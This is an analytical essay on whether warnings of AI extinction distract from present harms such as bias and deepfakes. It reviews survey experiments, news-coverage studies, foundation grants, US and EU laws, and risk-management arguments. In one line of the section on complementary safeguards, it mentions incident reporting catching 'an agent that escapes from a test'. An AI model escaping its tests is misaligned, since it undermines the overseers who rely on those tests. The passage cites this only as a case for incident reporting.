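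### What 10,800 people thought after reading headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments that tested part of the argument on the public. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran them between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

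The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

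Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits by whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
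| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also report values corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact just misses the 0.05 threshold, with a corrected value of 0.051.

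That fall is the only result that supports the distraction argument. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The simple average of the two estimates is a drop of roughly 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so a small effect is still possible. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

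Some readers have overstated the study's findings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the study "rather definitive" and claims that existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. Only the first experiment supports that claim after the correction. Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

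A more basic limitation is that participants didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. They could give ten out of ten to both deepfakes and extinction. The distraction argument is about choices between risks, such as which one a newspaper puts at the top of its front page. The researchers did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but the published article uses only the ratings to evaluate the argument. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read five headlines. They can't show how a year of alarming news affects voters, or how a legislator, a foundation or an editor divides a fixed amount of time or money.

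### Newspapers

News coverage is a more direct measure of attention. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles reporting negative effects of AI, from 27 countries. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement and the Nature editorial.

| Subject | Share of articles |
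|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| Privacy (part of the legal and rights group) | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias (part of the legal and rights group) | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |

Privacy appeared in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, only about one article in fourteen would have been affected. But the count gives a front-page warning from a Nobel laureate the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. It also covers only the quarter or so of articles that the researchers could download, since paywalls and dead links blocked the rest. GPT-4o sorted the articles and agreed only moderately well with human readers.

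The totals combine the months before and after the extinction statement, so they can't show whether one subject displaced another. Swedish opinion pieces give some idea of the trend. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) had three academics classify 74 pieces about AI, published up to October 2023, by whether they centred on a concrete present risk, a hypothetical or existential one, or no risk. The emphasis on short-term risks grew from 2022 onwards, as warnings of extinction were becoming common. The sample is small and comes from one country, so the trend is suggestive at best.

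Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets most often covered malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones most often covered social, economic and environmental harm. An American who reads only one kind of outlet may therefore get a narrow view of the risks, but neither kind concentrates on extinction.

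One reason may be that extinction doesn't hold people's interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI policy, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, warnings of extinction don't draw much attention away from other issues.

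### Funders and parliaments

Groups that work on present harms don't seem to have lost their funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy.

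These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding but little else. Foundations plan grants months ahead, and the groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. University research budgets could have changed differently, but no study seems to have tracked them by type of risk.

Parliaments have been slow to discuss even familiar harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) searched speeches in 33 parliaments and found 5,317 that connected AI or automation with work, 3,076 of them directly, and it calls such debate rare. The study doesn't compare these speeches with speeches about catastrophe, so it can't show whether one subject crowded out the other. To test that, researchers would have to count speeches on both subjects in the same parliaments before and after May 2023.

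The best example of catastrophe dominating an agenda is the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control, and only the fourth covered effects on society, such as bias and threats to democracy. The organisers said other international and national bodies were already working on those societal problems. That was a reasonable division of labour if the other bodies did that work, but ministers and reporters still spent most of the summit on catastrophe.

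### Laws on both kinds of harm

If warnings of catastrophe had crowded out attention to present harms, we would expect governments to have passed laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models and little else. The table lists some of the main American and European measures since 2024.

| Date | Measure | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The US communications regulator rules that robocalls with AI voices need the recipient's consent | Fraud and nuisance calls |
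| May 2024 | Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination by automated decisions |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Both present harms and large-scale risks |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | Catastrophe |
| May 2025 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Catastrophe |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, revised in 2026 | Catastrophe |
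| July 2026 | EU amendments to the AI Act | Sexual deepfakes, but with delays to rules on automated decisions |

In the United States, laws on present harms mostly came first. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress passed it almost unanimously, two years after the extinction statement, but has not passed a comparable law on frontier models. States have acted instead, starting with California's law on catastrophic risk. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois legislators have taken up the subject in SB 315.

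Few of the new laws concern fraud, but this is weak evidence that governments are neglecting it. Fraud was already illegal, with or without AI, so governments may need better enforcement more than new offences. Existing law covered sexual deepfakes less well, because many older laws applied only to real photographs.

The EU AI Act shows how a legislature can add one concern without dropping another. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, with extra duties for the most powerful models. They also kept and extended the restrictions on present harms, for example by banning the indiscriminate collection of photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases.

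The 2026 amendments are the most awkward part of this record. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A supporter of the distraction argument could therefore say that Europe regulated the most powerful models first and delayed protection for people whose job applications are wrongly rejected.

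The Commission, however, said it delayed the rules because the technical standards companies needed were late and because it wanted to reduce costs for business, reasons unrelated to extinction. Colorado legislators also postponed their law on automated decisions after businesses objected to it. The same EU amendments ban AI tools for making intimate images of people without consent, starting in December 2026. Legislators therefore delayed action on the present harm that many companies would have to pay to remedy, and acted faster on sexual deepfakes, which have visible victims and few defenders.

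A list of laws can't show which laws would have passed if nobody had warned of catastrophe. Committee staff who spent 2025 on frontier models might otherwise have written a better privacy law. But the record contains no clear case in which a government dropped a law on present harms to pass one on catastrophe.

Opponents of regulation have often threatened laws on present harms and laws on catastrophic risk together. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that covered fraud, privacy and discrimination as well as safety tests for powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That summer Congress considered blocking most state laws on AI for years, whatever harm they addressed. Groups concerned with child safety, consumer protection and catastrophic risk objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

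Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, has changed his mind partly because of events like these. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces a comment in which he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He separates distraction of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction of the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks neither has happened. He also thinks that since Biden's order, people concerned with safety and people concerned with ethics have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to work together. His admission carries some weight because he still doubts that catastrophe should be the priority.

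### How small a risk deserves attention?

Even if attention to catastrophe did take some attention away from present harms, it might still be justified. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, answers the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares this with the way hospitals and courts treat errors. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because a patient who has had one could die if sent home. A court accepts that some guilty people go free, because it considers convicting an innocent person worse.

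With AI, the worse error would be to dismiss a real danger of extinction, so Price puts a very heavy burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside. He objects that Nature's editors called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" without anything like the expertise or certainty needed to dismiss them, though he doesn't claim that the warnings are correct.

Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough guide to the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He treats that rate as an upper limit. A flight lasts a few hours, but he doesn't specify what period of AI development corresponds to one flight, and the choice determines whether even a skeptic's estimate of the risk is within the limit. If the period is a year, the limit comes to less than 0.001% by 2100, far below the 0.12% given by the median skeptic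 in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. If it is a day, the limit by 2100 is about 0.3%, which is above the skeptic's figure.

Price's rule is open to the same objection as Pascal's wager, but he replies that leading researchers don't think the danger from AI is tiny. The rule shows well why the subject deserves some attention. A government can't use it to decide how much, since that depends on what the attention would achieve.

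*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepts that extinction would be terrible but argues that a global priority must also be urgent. It argues that if the signatories of the extinction statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. This was a reasonable challenge to companies that were warning of extinction while building larger models. But a danger ten years away can also be urgent if the safeguard takes nine years to build.

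### Separating the risk from its politics

Many arguments about distraction are about motives. Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU AI Act. She may have been right about some of the signatories, but their motives don't determine whether the risk is real. Air pollution would still cause lung disease even if a tobacco company funded research on it to draw attention away from cigarettes.

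Sætra and Danaher therefore recommend assessing a risk separately from the politics of discussing it. They use a risk matrix, which sorts risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively put human extinction by AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at very high likelihood but lower impact. An organisation can then respond to each risk in proportion, by tolerating it, reducing it, transferring it to someone else (such as an insurer), or stopping the activity that causes it.

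They give the example of a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about long-term changes that could end the business. A competent board would prepare for both. The example makes the problem look easier than it is, because a board has one budget and the authority to divide it. No such body exists for AI. The public, legislators and companies decide separately, and nobody makes sure that the combined result is sensible.

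The matrix also has no dates. A 1% chance of disaster by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2100 would go in the same square, although the two call for very different schedules. Adding a time window to each entry would solve this.

Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics will refuse to take part. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link concern about extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics, and other critics think choosing which risks to measure is itself political. These critics have a point about the choice of risks, because a matrix that leaves out wrongful arrests makes those arrests look unimportant. But they can propose more entries for the matrix without sharing the concern about extinction. They could also use it to argue that catastrophe gets too much of regulators' scarce attention, which is a claim other people can check.

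### Where the two concerns help each other

Many writers reject the choice between present harms and catastrophe. Ashby argues in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy* that governments should address both, and Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Some safeguards help address both kinds of risk. If developers must report serious incidents, regulators can learn about a chatbot that encourages suicide and about an agent that escapes from a test. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps employees who discover illegal data collection or a hidden danger in a new model. Better computer security protects customers' records and makes it harder to steal a model that could help design a weapon.

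Other safeguards reduce one kind of harm but increase the other. To catch someone planning a biological attack, a company may have to monitor and store the conversations of millions of innocent users, which is a privacy loss. Publishing a model's full code and parameters lets outsiders look for bias, but it also lets anyone remove the filters that block dangerous requests. The two concerns also compete for money, since a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to both a hiring company and an AI laboratory. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concedes that limited resources force people to choose, but expects most measures against one kind of harm to be neutral or helpful for the other. That seems likely for rules on transparency and security, but less likely for surveillance.

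### Could everyday harms be the distraction?

People who fear catastrophe sometimes argue the reverse, that attention to present harms crowds out work on preventing catastrophe. The LessWrong essay claims that concerns about AI "ethics" have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration and many members of Congress that it is hard to get them to listen to warnings about extinction. A reader adds that someone who sees a present harm as the main problem may fix only that harm, and draw money and talented people away from research on controlling much more capable systems.

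A small distraction from catastrophic risks could do far more damage than a small distraction from present harms, because the timing of the work matters more. Research on controlling a dangerous system is of little use if it finishes after the system has arrived, whereas a late spam filter still stops later spam.

The evidence that concern about present harms delays action on catastrophic risk is no better than the evidence for the reverse. California may be an example. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected partly that it singled out the largest models without considering whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The state passed a milder law on catastrophic risk a year later. But technology companies had also lobbied hard against SB 1047, so concern about everyday uses may have had little to do with the delay.

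The reader who worried about the loss of money and talent also pointed out that a study of whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms doesn't show whether headlines about present harms reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi may already have the data to find out, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks too. Their article doesn't discuss the effect on those ratings, but they have published the data, so other researchers could check without running a new experiment.
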